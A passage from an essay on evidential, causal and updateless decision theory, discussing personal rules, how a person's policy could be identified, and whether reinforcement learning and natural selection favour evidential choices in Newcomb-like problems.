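and he abstains. His tastes are the same as before. The later evenings tip the balance because he sees them from far enough away to prefer the larger reward. With exponential discounting, where each day's delay shrinks value by the same proportion, grouping the evenings would not help. Anyone who preferred drinking tonight would prefer it for the whole series.

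Abstaining tonight is worth 1 less to him than drinking, but over the next ten evenings, abstaining every time is worth about 3.9 more than drinking every time. Abstaining tonight therefore only has to raise his chance of abstaining on each later evening by about 26 percentage points, so he doesn't need to be certain that tonight decides what he does on all of them. This figure plays the same role as diagnostic value in the prisoner's dilemma, and Ainslie compares the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma between a person's present and later selves.

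So EDT alone can lead an agent who evaluates single acts to follow something like a policy. The man keeps a rule because of what he could infer about his future from breaking it, without having to consult the plan that looked best last week.

CDT may be enough here too. Ainslie calls the mechanism recursive self-prediction, because a person's forecast of his own behaviour feeds back into the behaviour. If drinking tonight makes the man lose faith in his rule, and he drinks tomorrow because he has lost faith, then tonight's drink is a cause of tomorrow's. His reason not to drink tonight would be purely evidential if drinking only revealed a weakness of character that would lead him to drink tomorrow regardless. As with the reluctant swimmer, if he knew he would forget tonight's choice, he would lose most of the causal reason but keep the evidential one.

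Kirby and Guastello (2001), in *Making choices in anticipation of similar future choices can increase self-control*, tested grouping by offering students smaller rewards soon or larger ones later. The students chose the larger rewards more often when one decision settled a whole series than when they chose one at a time, as hyperbolic discounting implies. Merely suggesting that the present choice would predict later ones also led students to choose the larger rewards more often, though the effect was smaller. This second result is more relevant to EDT, because a decision that settles the whole series causes the later rewards. However, the suggestion may have made some students want to set themselves a good precedent.

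Personal rules also fail in cases where UDT would not. On the last evening before the man moves to a country without alcohol, his choice predicts no later drinking and sets no precedent, so the rule gives him no reason to abstain. He also has little reason to abstain if he can convince himself that tonight is a special occasion, because his choice is then weak evidence of what he will do on ordinary evenings. A man who carried out the policy he had judged best beforehand would abstain on the last evening too, and would make exceptions only for occasions that the policy already allowed.

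## What is a person's policy, and can it be identified?

A man who drinks on a special occasion may be abandoning his rule about drinking, or he may be following a rule that always allowed it on such occasions. Nobody can tell which just by seeing him drink, because other people see only his acts and not the whole policy, which is what UDT ranks. To say what someone's policy is, and whether UDT would recommend it, we have to decide how to describe the situations they face, what point in time to evaluate the policy from, and what they want.

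Suppose Nora loses her wallet at a railway station. A stranger lends her $50 for the fare home, and she promises to send it back. The stranger doesn't know her surname and will never see her again. A week later, Nora has to decide whether to send the money.

### Situations that never arise

Nora's life shows only what she does in the situations she meets. If there are 30 possible situations with two possible acts in each, watching her in ten of them rules out all but 1 in 1,024 of her possible policies, which still leaves more than a million.

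The situations in which we never observe a person are often the ones that matter for UDT. In the counterfactual mugging, Omega pays people on tails if it predicts they would have paid on heads, but after tails nobody sees whether they would have. Sometimes a person's policy itself prevents the situation that would reveal it. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, a forum post from July 2026, describes a near-perfect predictor who threatens to publish an embarrassing secret unless the victim pays $100. He makes the threat only if he expects her to pay, so someone whose policy is to refuse will almost never receive it. To an observer, she looks the same as someone who would have paid but had no secrets.

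If we asked Nora what she would do, she would state a policy that she might not follow. Advance answers differ from actual choices in some of the experiments that compare them. People's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions, according to evidence cited in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018). Asking may also create a policy where there was none, since someone who has said aloud that she would repay a stranger may then feel bound to do it.

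Knowing what Nora would do in every situation wouldn't show that she is updateless. An agent following EDT also does something in every situation, so it has a policy in this minimal sense too. Nora resembles a UDT agent only if her policy is close to the one that scores best by her prior. The best-scoring policy depends on how we set up the problem.

### How finely to describe a situation

We could describe Nora's situation as "I promised to repay someone", or add that the lender can't trace her or that she has since lost her job. Each added detail lets a policy treat more cases differently.

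Suppose that getting home is worth $300 to Nora and that repaying normally costs her $50. In one month out of five she is short of money, and losing $50 then hurts as much as losing $200 would normally. Strangers lend to her with probability 0.9 if her policy is always to repay, and with probability q if it is to repay except in a bad month. Judged from before the loan, the two policies are worth

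- always repaying: 0.9 × ($300 − 0.8 × $50 − 0.2 × $200) = $198
- repaying except in a bad month: q × ($300 − 0.8 × $50) = $260q.

The policy with the exception is better if q is above about 76%. If strangers can't detect the exception, q is also 90% and UDT recommends making the exception. If they can detect it and lend only half the time, UDT recommends always repaying. So when Nora keeps the money in a bad month, she may be breaking the best policy or following it, depending on how well strangers can detect the exception.

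Describing situations too coarsely can also make UDT seem to lead to bad choices. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) imagines someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but tasted both and found she prefers hummus. He objects that if she judged by her prior, she would still choose avocado. Abram Demski replied in the comments that liking avocado better and liking hummus better are different situations, and a policy can assign a different sandwich to each. If her prior gives a 60% chance that she prefers avocado, and the sandwich she prefers is worth 1 and the other 0, always choosing avocado has an expected value of 0.6. Choosing whichever she turns out to prefer has an expected value of 1.

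The reply works for sandwiches because she can easily imagine both results of the tasting. Nora probably never considered losing her job between the loan and the repayment. If her policy has to cover that possibility, we must either extend one of her general rules to it or work out the best answer for her. If we work out the answer for her, we are no longer describing a policy she had.

### Which acts count as the same decision?

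Nora also borrows ladders from her neighbour, has a bank loan and tells her sister she will call. If returning the ladders, repaying the loan and calling all count as "keeping one's word", then forgetting to call is evidence about how she will treat the stranger. If the relevant decision is "repaying somebody who can't make me", only two or three acts in her life may bear on it. Under EDT, how these acts are classed affects what she should do as well as what we can infer. The drinker who saw tonight as a test case had a reason to abstain only because he grouped tonight with the coming evenings.

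MacAskill argues that there may be no fact about whether two processes follow the same procedure. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The physical workings of the foreign calculator are compatible with two readings. It may work out the sum and then reverse its sign, if the minus sign means the same in both countries, or it may do the same thing as ours in a different notation, if the foreigners use the minus sign for positive numbers.

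The same acts can fit different rules, even though the acts themselves seem less open to reinterpretation because the $50 either reaches the stranger or doesn't. Repaying one stranger in June and cheating another in July would be inconsistent if Nora's rule is to keep her promises, but not if her rule is to do whatever she feels like.

### From what moment, and with what prior?

UDT evaluates a policy from a moment before the agent learned its situation, but there are many such moments. Nora could judge her policy from just before the stranger decided to lend, from the morning of the journey or from childhood.

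The moment from which a policy is judged can change the verdict. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out that the commitment a causal chooser would have made in Newcomb's problem depends on when she could have made it and how the predictor works. Suppose the predictor examined the agent's genes at birth. No later commitment can affect the prediction, so the causal version of UDT still takes two boxes if it judges from any moment after birth. It takes one box only if it judges from an imagined moment before birth when the agent could somehow choose her own genes. The evidential version takes one box as usual, because an agent's commitment is evidence of which genes she has.

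Nora's lender may work like either kind of predictor. If the stranger watched her face as she promised, a sincere resolution to repay could have helped cause the loan. But if the stranger lends to anyone with a country accent, because country people mostly repay, no resolution at the station would have made a difference, and the causal version gives her no reason to repay. The evidential version also gives her no reason if she evaluates her policy at the station, because she already knows how she speaks, and her policy is no further evidence of how strangers will treat her. It favours repaying only if she evaluates her policy from a standpoint where she doesn't yet know her own accent, and there may never have been a time when she didn't know it but did know how strangers decide whom to trust.

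The prior in a puzzle about Omega has to include the rules of Omega's game but not the result of the coin toss, whereas a real person often learns both at once. We then have to construct a state of mind that she never had and decide what it includes. Her actual childhood beliefs would include superstitions that she has since rejected. We could instead give the child an adult's knowledge, minus whatever the puzzle requires her to forget, but we would still have to decide what to remove.

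It isn't even clear whether the prior should include mathematics. Suppose Omega replaces the coin with a remote digit of π. If the digit is odd, Omega asks for $1,000, and if it is even, Omega pays $1,000,000 to anyone who would have paid on odd. The digit turns out to be odd. A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 under a prior that treats odd and even as equally likely, but −$1,000 under a prior that includes every truth of arithmetic. Someone who refuses to pay could be following UDT with the second prior, or could have started with the first and updated on the digit.

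### Whose reasoning matches mine?

Evidential reasoning about other people requires similar judgements. If Nora wonders whether other borrowers will repay when she does, she has to decide which borrowers are like her and in what respect.

Cooper and colleagues represent the dependence between two players by a curve. In one of their examples, a woman who cooperates with probability p expects her twin to cooperate with probability

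F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

She expects her twin to cooperate with probability 1/6 if she is sure to defect, and 5/6 if she is sure to cooperate. The curve shows how strongly the two choices are linked, but not why. Such a curve would be hard to draw for two real people. We would need to know what the second person would do under each of the first person's possible policies, and the first person has only one policy at a time.

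An account based on shared reasoning might provide the missing explanation, but Levinstein and Soares concede in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020) that functional decision theory still lacks one. MacAskill adds that predictors often don't reproduce a person's reasoning. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, someone who knows only a player's nationality can predict better than chance.

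Defenders of functional decision theory reply that two people need to share only the part of their reasoning that settles the case. Two strangers in a stag hunt may both recognise the game, compare the same payoffs and consider how far to trust each other. Their choices can then match even if they have little else in common. If they each had to draw a picture to make a child laugh, their drawings would differ, because far more of each person's character would go into them.

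This makes it more plausible that ordinary people's choices depend on common reasoning. It also makes irrelevant differences easier to ignore. Cooper and colleagues give the example of twins with differently coloured shoes. The twins make different observations, so they are in different situations on the finest description, but the colour of their shoes needn't affect how they decide whether to cooperate.

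Nobody has a tested method for finding which part of a person's reasoning settles a case. If Nora repays because she gave her word and another borrower repays because he fears the stranger will find him, their acts match by coincidence. Researchers could investigate by varying the details. Raising the sum to $500 or making the lender untraceable might change the other borrower's choice but not Nora's. But two people could respond differently despite having the same reasons, because one is richer, or happen to respond alike for different reasons.

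Thinking about the match between one's own choice and other people's can also weaken it. The voter discussed earlier treats her own decision as evidence of 40,000 extra votes for her party. If she votes only because of this argument, her choice may be evidence mainly about other people who reason the same way. If they make up one in a hundred of the party's supporters, she should expect only about 400 extra votes. Most people don't reason explicitly about decision theory, so explicit evidential reasoners may have less evidence about others than they assume. Many people may do something similar without putting it into words, but whether they match the voter again depends on which part of their reasoning counts.

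### When the whole policy is known

Mindermann and Armstrong's main result concerns a problem that would remain even if we knew everything Nora would do. They were asking whether a machine could learn what people want by watching them. In their model, a person has a reward function R, which says how much she values each act in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy π. The planner includes all her reasoning and all her biases. A pair fits her behaviour if

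p(R) = π.

For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects them. The observed policy therefore doesn't rule out any set of preferences at all.

The table below shows this for a single act, Nora's repayment. In the first three rows, she follows CDT, UDT and EDT respectively. The last three rows adapt the odd pairs that Mindermann and Armstrong use in their proof.

| What Nora wants | How she chooses | Why she repays |
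|---|---|---|
| Money, and to keep her word, which is worth $80 to her | CDT | Keeping her word is worth more than $50 |
| Only money | UDT, judged from before the loan | Strangers lend more often to people who will repay |
| Only money, including $200 that a colleague owes her | EDT | Repaying makes her 30 percentage points more confident that the colleague will pay, which is worth $60 |
| Nothing | By a fixed list of responses | The list tells her to repay |
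| To do whatever the list tells her | By satisfying her wishes at once | Repaying is on the list |
| To break her word | By always choosing what she wants least | Repaying is what she wants least |

Mindermann and Armstrong argue that the last three rows, though they look absurd, are very simple, so we can't dismiss them as needlessly complicated. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Any pair that fits also generates the policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. A program for one of the pairs in these rows needs only the policy's program and a few extra instructions, so it is close to the minimum length.

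A sensible description of Nora probably needs a longer program, because it also has to specify which of her acts are mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong don't prove this, but they point out that people disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures, and that some of Slovic and Tversky's participants changed their minds about the Allais choices after hearing an argument.

They do have a proof for the reversed pair. Let −R give every act the opposite value, and let −p be the planner that responds to any reward function as p would respond to its opposite. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so if the original pair fits Nora's behaviour, so does a pair in which she has the opposite preferences and is very bad at satisfying them. The reversed pair is more complex by only two minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to determine whether Nora likes keeping promises or hates it.

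One objection is that this argument would also show that simplicity can't help physicists find the laws of nature, since they too could put the whole history of the universe into the starting conditions and have laws that do nothing. The objection is also that a description can contain more information than the policy without needing a longer program. Nora's real wants and reasoning may be the shortest way to generate what she does, just as the laws of physics may be the shortest way to generate what happens. This weakens the case against the sensible description, but it doesn't remove the tie with the reversed pair. Also, we can predict Nora's behaviour without separating her wants from her reasoning, but whether she follows EDT or UDT is partly a question about that separation.

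More observations can distinguish the first three rows of the table, but only with an extra assumption. Suppose strangers start lending to half of all borrowers at random, and repaying still costs $50. For the Nora who wants only money and follows UDT, a policy of repaying is now worth 0.5 × $250 = $125 and a policy of keeping the money is worth 0.5 × $300 = $150, so she stops repaying. The Nora who values her word keeps repaying. The evidential Nora stops repaying once her colleague has paid. But a theorist could still say that Nora follows CDT throughout and values her word less when lenders judge borrowers poorly. To rule this out, we have to assume that her values don't depend on how well lenders judge people.

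Mindermann and Armstrong call such assumptions normative because they concern what a person values or what counts as reasonable, and observation alone can't establish them. They think people must share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about what others want and when others have been irrational.

One candidate assumption is that regret usually shows what a person wanted. If Nora keeps the money one month and later feels bad about it, this assumption counts against the rows in which she wants nothing or wants to break her word. It doesn't exclude every strange account, since Nora might want to hide her true feelings and be so bad at it that she reveals them. But once we have seen her choose and heard her regrets many times, the strange accounts need more and more special clauses, and a preference for simpler accounts begins to count against them.

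People sometimes express regret out of politeness or hide it to spare someone's feelings, so we need to know when to believe them. Even sincere regret may not distinguish UDT from a taste for loyalty. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, a character who has reached the city wishes he could leave without paying the driver. He sounds like someone who would rather have the money but follows his policy anyway. Later in the post, a character facing a much worse choice keeps to his policy partly because he would hate himself for betraying his past self. CDT can count that self-hatred as a bad consequence of breaking the policy, so we can't tell from his feelings which theory he follows.

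### Do UDT and EDT answer different questions?

Some philosophers think that UDT and EDT needn't compete, because one evaluates policies and the other evaluates acts. If so, people could approximate both.

MacAskill develops a view of this kind about CDT and functional decision theory. He distinguishes a standard of success from a procedure for achieving it. In chess, the standard is checkmate, but a beginner does better following rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. His "Global CDT" applies CDT's standard to everything, including acts, characters and rules. Once Nora is home, her best act is to keep the $50, but the best sort of person for her to be is someone who repays, if strangers can tell which sort she is. EDT could be extended in the same way.

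The 2026 post also separates the two questions. It calls the study of policies "commitment theory" and quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks much of the disagreement is about what decision theory is for. But the post rejects Global CDT, because a rule or character formed in advance may not cover situations that nobody foresaw. Global CDT also seems to fail when Omega uses a digit of π. If the digit is odd, it could never really have been even, and an agent that has learned the digit gives no weight to what would have happened if it had been even.

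Nora must either send the money or keep it, and neither version of the peace determines which she will do. If she admires people who repay but keeps the $50, her admiration is weak evidence that she is updateless.

MacAskill judges acts separately mainly because of a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, someone who knows exactly what each act will bring should choose the act with the best result. In his example, an agent must choose between two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she chooses it, and choosing Right costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases expected her to choose Right and so put the bomb in Left. Functional decision theory recommends Left, since agents who choose Left nearly always find it empty and save $100. MacAskill finds this recommendation absurd because this agent can see the bomb.

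One commenter noted that the verdict depends on which situation the predictor considered. If she predicted what the agent would do on seeing an empty Left box, the best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when Left holds a bomb, so the agent never burns. The recommendation to take Left despite the bomb follows only if she predicted what the agent would do on seeing the bomb. The 2026 post states this assumption explicitly in its version of the problem.

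In his reply to MacAskill, Demski rejected starting the problem with the bomb already in view. He argued that anyone who states a decision problem should be able to say how agents get into it, and should judge them by how well they do in that whole process. The process only needs to take an agent's way of choosing as input and return a result, so it can include a predictor who checks what the agent would do in a situation that never happens. On this view, UDT and EDT are rivals after all, because we can put both kinds of agent through the same process and compare their average results.

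In Nora's case, suppose strangers lend to 90% of the people who will repay and 10% of those who won't, and ignore the bad months. Borrowers who follow UDT repay and gain 0.9 × $250 = $225 on average. Borrowers who care only about money and follow EDT keep the $50 once they are home, so they gain 0.1 × $300 = $30 on average.

Some familiar problems fail this test for certain agents. If everyone in a population followed CDT, they would all smoke in the gene example, so smoking would be no sign of the gene among them. They would face the problem as stated only if someone gave them false statistics. By contrast, any agent can go through the process at the station.

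Another argument, which doesn't rely on averages, is that an agent is more than a series of separate choosers, because its decisions normally serve common purposes. At the station, a money-minded Nora who follows EDT would pay up to $195 for a device that would force her to repay and show strangers that she had to. At home, she would pay up to $50 to escape from it. Advice that has her pay for a constraint and then pay to escape it is poor advice for one person, even if each piece of it is the best answer to some question.

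Defenders of EDT can reply that Nora at home has no reason to care how borrowers do on average, since she already has the loan. Comparing averages also requires specifying how common each kind of stranger is, which amounts to a prior, while EDT requires only the probabilities she has now.

The argument from common purposes also depends on what she wants. Someone who refuses to pay Omega after heads may care only about the world in which the coin actually landed heads. An updateless agent with those concerns would also refuse. Her refusal therefore can't show whether she updated on the toss or never cared about what she would have won on tails.

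## Would learning and natural selection produce evidential choosers?

People's choices seldom show which decision theory they follow, so it helps to ask which theory natural selection and learning from reward would favour. Both can lead to the choices EDT recommends, but only under certain conditions, and they sometimes favour the opposite choice. An organism can also make the choices EDT recommends without reasoning evidentially.

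### Repeating what worked

According to psychology's law of effect, organisms tend to repeat acts that were followed by reward. Oesterheld (2018) argues in *Doing what has worked well in the past* that a learner who does this in Newcomb-like problems will end up choosing as EDT recommends.

Suppose a woman plays Newcomb's problem hundreds of times against a predictor who is right 99% of the time. She keeps a running average of what she got after each choice, and usually makes the choice with the higher average. She can do this without any opinion about what causes what. Her average approaches $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two. These are the expected utilities that EDT assigns, because the average reward after an act is an estimate of Σ P(o | a) · U(o).

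She does have to judge each act only by the rewards she received. If she saw after every round what the other choice would have paid, she would notice that taking both boxes always pays $1,000 more, and she would learn to take both if she used that comparison. The learner in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) uses only rewards it has obtained, partly to avoid such comparisons. But people often regret what they missed, and this regret would push them towards CDT.

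The correlation also has to show up in the learner's own experience. Suppose a hardy constitution makes people both enjoy winter swimming and sleep well, but swimming itself has no effect on sleep. Across the population, swimmers sleep better. But a reluctant swimmer has the same constitution every night, so if she swims on days picked at random, she will sleep no better after them. She will learn from her own experience that swimming doesn't help her sleep, while someone who learned by watching the neighbours might conclude that it does.

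### When the predictor knows only the learner's habits

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies a common kind of learning program. The program keeps an estimate of how much reward each act brings, mostly picks the act with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries the others. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds either 10 or nothing, and the other box holds 5.

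If the predictor predicts the act itself with 90% accuracy, taking one box pays 9 on average and taking both pays 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6. The program learns to take one box, as Oesterheld's argument implies. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) also ran standard learning algorithms on Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, and found that the algorithms learned the solution that maximises expected utility.

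Bell and colleagues were mainly interested in a predictor who knows only the learner's probabilities. If the learner takes one box with probability p, this predictor fills the opaque box with probability p, whatever the learner then does. Taking one box pays 10p on average, and taking both pays 10p + 5.

| Probability of one-boxing | Average from one box | Average from two boxes | Average overall |
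|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |

Taking two boxes pays more in every row, so the learner does it more and more often. Its overall average payoff, 5 + 5p, therefore falls towards 5, whereas always taking one box would have earned it 10.

Applying EDT to single acts goes wrong in the same way here. An agent that knows its own probabilities gets no further evidence about the box's contents from its choice, so under EDT it should take both boxes. UDT compares policies and recommends always taking one box.

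A learner whose habits change can get a misleading record, though. Suppose it takes one box 90% of the time for 100 rounds, then 10% of the time for another 100. Two boxes pay more in both periods, but over all 200 rounds one box averages 8.2 and two boxes 6.8, because most of the one-boxing happened while the box was usually full. A learner with a long memory might therefore go back to one box for a while, but it wouldn't stay there if it kept experimenting, since its occasional tries at two boxes would pay nearly 15.

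Bell and colleagues prove that such learners can settle only on ratifiable policies. A policy is ratifiable if every act it might select has the highest expected reward available, given that the agent is following that policy. The result holds if the learner almost always ends up picking the act it rates highest, and its ratings become accurate once its policy settles. In their Newcomb problem, the only ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes.

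This also rules out cooperation with a copy that follows the same policy but makes its own random draws. In such a symmetric game, a policy is ratifiable only if the two players following it are in a Nash equilibrium, and in the prisoner's dilemma that requires both to defect. A learner would also do badly in Parfit's hitchhiker, because it would learn not to pay once in town, and a driver who can predict its behavior would stop offering it lifts.

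A ratifiable policy can also be the best one. In the Death in Damascus problem, the agent must be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and Death, who knows the agent's probabilities, has already picked a city to wait in. Choosing each city half the time is both the only ratifiable policy and the best one, but a learner that always strongly favours one act can't settle on an even split. In a variant where dying in Aleppo is less bad, the best policy is to go there two-thirds of the time, and learners that sharpened their preferences slowly enough reliably settled on it. For another problem, with three acts, Bell and colleagues prove that a broad class of learners will almost certainly never settle on any policy.

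The result is weaker for a learner that stops experimenting. Such a learner can settle on any policy that always picks the same act, including one-boxing, because it never finds out what the other act would yield.

### Do people learn like this?

People may learn partly through this kind of reinforcement. Friends and employers usually know a person's character better than they know what she will do on a given afternoon, so they are more like the predictor who knows only probabilities. If so, people should learn from experience that an occasional lapse benefits them. But others often find out about the lapse and trust the person less, which gives her an ordinary causal reason not to repeat it.

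People can also adopt a policy deliberately and judge it as a whole. Somebody might resolve to stop lying, notice after a year that colleagues confide in her more, and credit the resolution. Bell and colleagues note that in earlier models, learners who assign values to whatever they choose, including whole policies, usually converge on the option with the highest evidential expected utility. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites their results as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. So what people learn in these situations depends on whether they credit the act or the rule behind it, and nobody seems to have tested this in a Newcomb-like experiment.

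People also use causal models, as Hagmayer and Meder found, so they may work out that the prediction doesn't depend on today's act long before they learn it from experience. They also get much less practice than the programs, some of which ran for 5,000 rounds of a very simple problem. Even with that much practice, Bell and colleagues report, the programs often learned slowly.

Much of what people learn comes from approval, not from the results of their acts. Oesterheld (2019) studied an agent that tries to maximise the score an overseer gives it, where the overseer bases the score on the expected utility of the agent's act. Two decision theories then guide the agent, its own and the overseer's. If a father praises his daughter for whatever he calculates was the best choice, she may learn to choose as he calculates, even where the results alone would have taught her something else. (Whole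 communities pass on rules in a similar way.)

### When like meets like

In the simplest models of natural selection, organisms inherit an act rather than learn it, and the act spreads if those who perform it leave more offspring than average. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators have 3 offspring each and two defectors have 1 each, while a defector paired with a cooperator has 4 and the cooperator has 0. If organisms pair up at random and a share p of them cooperate, cooperators average 3p offspring and defectors average 4p + (1 − p) = 3p + 1. Defectors always average one more, so cooperation dies out.

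Now suppose that like tends to meet like. With probability r, an organism automatically meets its own type, and otherwise it meets a random member of the population. Then

P(partner cooperates | cooperator) = r + (1 − r)p

P(partner cooperates | defector) = (1 − r)p.

Cooperators average 3r + 3(1 − r)p and defectors average 1 + 3(1 − r)p. The difference is 3r − 1, so cooperation spreads whenever r is above 1/3, however rare it is at first. For example, with r = 0.5 and only 10% cooperating, cooperators average 1.65 and defectors 1.15.

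These averages use probabilities conditional on the act, as EDT does. In *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision*, Skyrms concluded that Jeffrey's version of EDT is the correct framework for evolution with correlated pairing. Daley and Sadowski's α also had to reach the threshold of 1/3 in a game with these payoffs.

Biologists know the result as Hamilton's rule, after W. D. Hamilton. An act that lowers the actor's fitness by c and raises its partner's by b will spread if rb > c, and here b is 3 and c is 1. *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour* (Okasha and Martens, 2016) defines r as the difference between the two conditional probabilities above. Early work defined it by ancestry instead, which gives 1/2 for full siblings and 1/4 for a grandparent and grandchild. By that measure, selection would favour cooperation in this game between siblings,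 but not between grandparents and grandchildren or between strangers, for whom r is about zero.

### Newcomb's problem as an evolutionary game

In Skyrms's setting, organisms inherit an act, whereas in Albert and Heiner's (2001) *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, selection acts on ways of reasoning. Predictors meet two types of players and can tell them apart. "Backtrackers" take their own predictability into account when they calculate expected utility, so they take one box. Players of the other type ignore it and take both boxes. With the standard prizes and perfect predictors, backtrackers get $1,000,000 each and the others get $1,000, so backtracking spreads if players with more money have more offspring.

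Nothing in this requires backward causation, because a player's type comes first and causes both the prediction and the choice.

The argument depends on predictors being able to recognise types. A mutant that looked like a backtracker but took both boxes would get $1,001,000, more than a real backtracker gets. With the standard prizes, predictors can keep such mutants from spreading by filling the box even 0.1 percentage points more often for real backtrackers than for mimics. In everyday exchanges, the gain from cheating is much larger relative to the value of being trusted, so predictors would need to be much better at telling the two apart. An organism that took one box out of habit or modesty would do just as well as a backtracker, provided the predictors recognised it as a one-boxer.

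### False beliefs about payoffs

In *Evolving useful delusions*, Kaznatcheev, Montrey and Shultz (2014) simulated competition between two psychological mechanisms that can produce cooperation. They placed 500 agents on a random network, where each agent played prisoner's dilemmas with three neighbours. In every cycle 10% of the agents died and their neighbours' offspring replaced them. Neighbours who had earned more were more likely to supply the replacement.

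On the scale used in the simulation, mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection 0, while a lone cooperator gets U and a lone defector gets V. The true payoffs determined who reproduced, but the agents didn't know them. Each agent inherited its own beliefs about U and V. It also learned from experience how often partners cooperated when it cooperated (p) and when it defected (q), and intended to cooperate if

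p + (1 − p)U > qV.

This is EDT's formula, although the agents had no real reason to expect p and q to differ, since partners couldn't respond to an agent's actions.

Some agents also had a bias meant to represent quasi-magical thinking. After each game, such an agent counted what it would have done in its partner's place as a second observation of the partner. Suppose an agent has cooperated four times and defected four times, and half of its partners cooperated in each case. An unbiased agent estimates both p and q at 50%, while a biased agent estimates p at 70% and q at 30%. Suppose both also know the true payoffs, U = −0.3 and V = 1.3. To the biased agent, cooperating looks worth 0.61 and defecting 0.39, so it cooperates. To the unbiased agent, cooperating looks worth 0.35 and defecting 0.65, so it defects.

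When helping gave a partner about 4.3 times what the helper gave up, most agents evolved false beliefs under which cooperation was the only sensible choice, and none came to see the game correctly. When the ratio was only about 2.1, most evolved roughly accurate beliefs. Quasi-magical thinking also produced cooperation in the settings more favorable to it, but significantly less than false beliefs about payoffs did. False beliefs also sustained cooperation in settings where the researchers expected it to collapse.

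One reason may be that a false belief about payoffs can make cooperation look best whatever the partner does. A quasi-magical thinker still takes actual defections into account, and will stop cooperating if there are enough of them. The simulation also let payoff beliefs vary continuously but made quasi-magical thinking all-or-nothing, so the comparison may not have been quite fair.

Neither bias could have produced cooperation by itself. Kaznatcheev and colleagues note that cooperation would not emerge without the network under any reasonable account of how agents decide. Offspring settle next to their parents, so cooperators mostly have cooperative neighbours, as in Skyrms's models. Selection acts on this correlation between families, but an agent can't discover it by varying its own behaviour, just as the reluctant swimmer can't discover the population's correlation from her own nights.

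A human counterpart of the false payoffs might be pleasure in cooperating, or guilt about cheating, both of which are motives that CDT accepts.

### From favoured acts to ways of reasoning

Biologists often treat organisms as if they were rational agents pursuing reproductive success. The philosopher Elliott Sober called this the heuristic of personification, on which selection favours a trait if and only if a rational individual trying to maximise its fitness would choose it. The heuristic runs into trouble when pairing is correlated, because an individual that follows CDT and cares only about its own offspring would defect in a prisoner's dilemma even where selection favours cooperation. One could conclude that the imaginary individual should follow EDT, but one could equally keep CDT and change the individual's goals.

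Okasha and Martens explore the second option by asking which goals would give two rational players a Nash equilibrium that matches the outcome of selection. Hamilton's candidate was inclusive fitness, which Okasha and Martens define as one's own payoff plus r times the partner's. In 1979 the biologist Alan Grafen suggested another goal, a weighted average of two payoffs. The payoff one would get if the partner made the same choice has weight r, and the payoff from the partner's actual choice has weight 1 − r. Grafen's formula has the same form as the α model.

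In the game above, both goals lead to cooperation exactly when selection does. This can fail when two cooperators achieve more together than the sum of their separate contributions. Suppose joint cooperation gives each player 3.5 instead of 3, and r is 0.3. The first cooperators to appear meet each other 30% of the time and average 0.3 × 3.5 = 1.05, compared with 1 for defectors, so cooperation spreads and eventually takes over. The table shows how a player who expects the partner to defect would see the choice.

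| What the player maximises | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 0 | 1 |
| Own payoff plus 0.3 × partner's | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Grafen's average | 1.05 | 1 |

Players could get stuck defecting on each other if they maximised inclusive fitness, but not if they maximised Grafen's average. Okasha and Martens prove that, in their model, Grafen's average matches the outcome of selection whether or not the benefits simply add up. They leave open whether this holds with several partners or more realistic genetics, and they assume relatedness (r) stays constant as the population evolves.

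Okasha and Martens treat Grafen's average as a utility function, something the player wants, so a causal reasoner could maximise it. Maximising it may look like a sign of evidential reasoning because a selfish player with α = 0.3 would maximise the same average. Other utility functions would lead to the same choices, because adding a constant to a player's payoffs against a given partner doesn't change which choice is best.

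Biologists can calculate the payoff of cooperating in two mathematically equivalent ways. With r = 0.5 and the original payoffs, a cooperator loses 1 by helping under both methods. Direct fitness adds the extra 1.5 that a cooperator receives because its partners are more often cooperators than a defector's are. The act indicates this extra help but doesn't cause it. Inclusive fitness instead adds the help that the act causes, which is 3 to the partner, multiplied by r to give 1.5. In *Hamilton Meets Causal Decision Theory*, Martens compares the structure of inclusive fitness theory to that of CDT and argues that only inclusive fitness separates the causes properly. Because the two methods are equivalent, the success of conditional probabilities in predicting evolution can't show that organisms reason with them.

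In some cases selection favours acts that EDT rejects. Suppose a gene for hardiness makes people enjoy winter swimming, and a separately inherited mutation makes its carriers swim whether they are hardy or not. Carriers are no hardier than anyone else, so if swimming uses energy and does no good, selection removes the mutation. Yet swimmers are hardier on average than non-swimmers, and someone who applied that correlation to herself would have a reason under EDT to swim.

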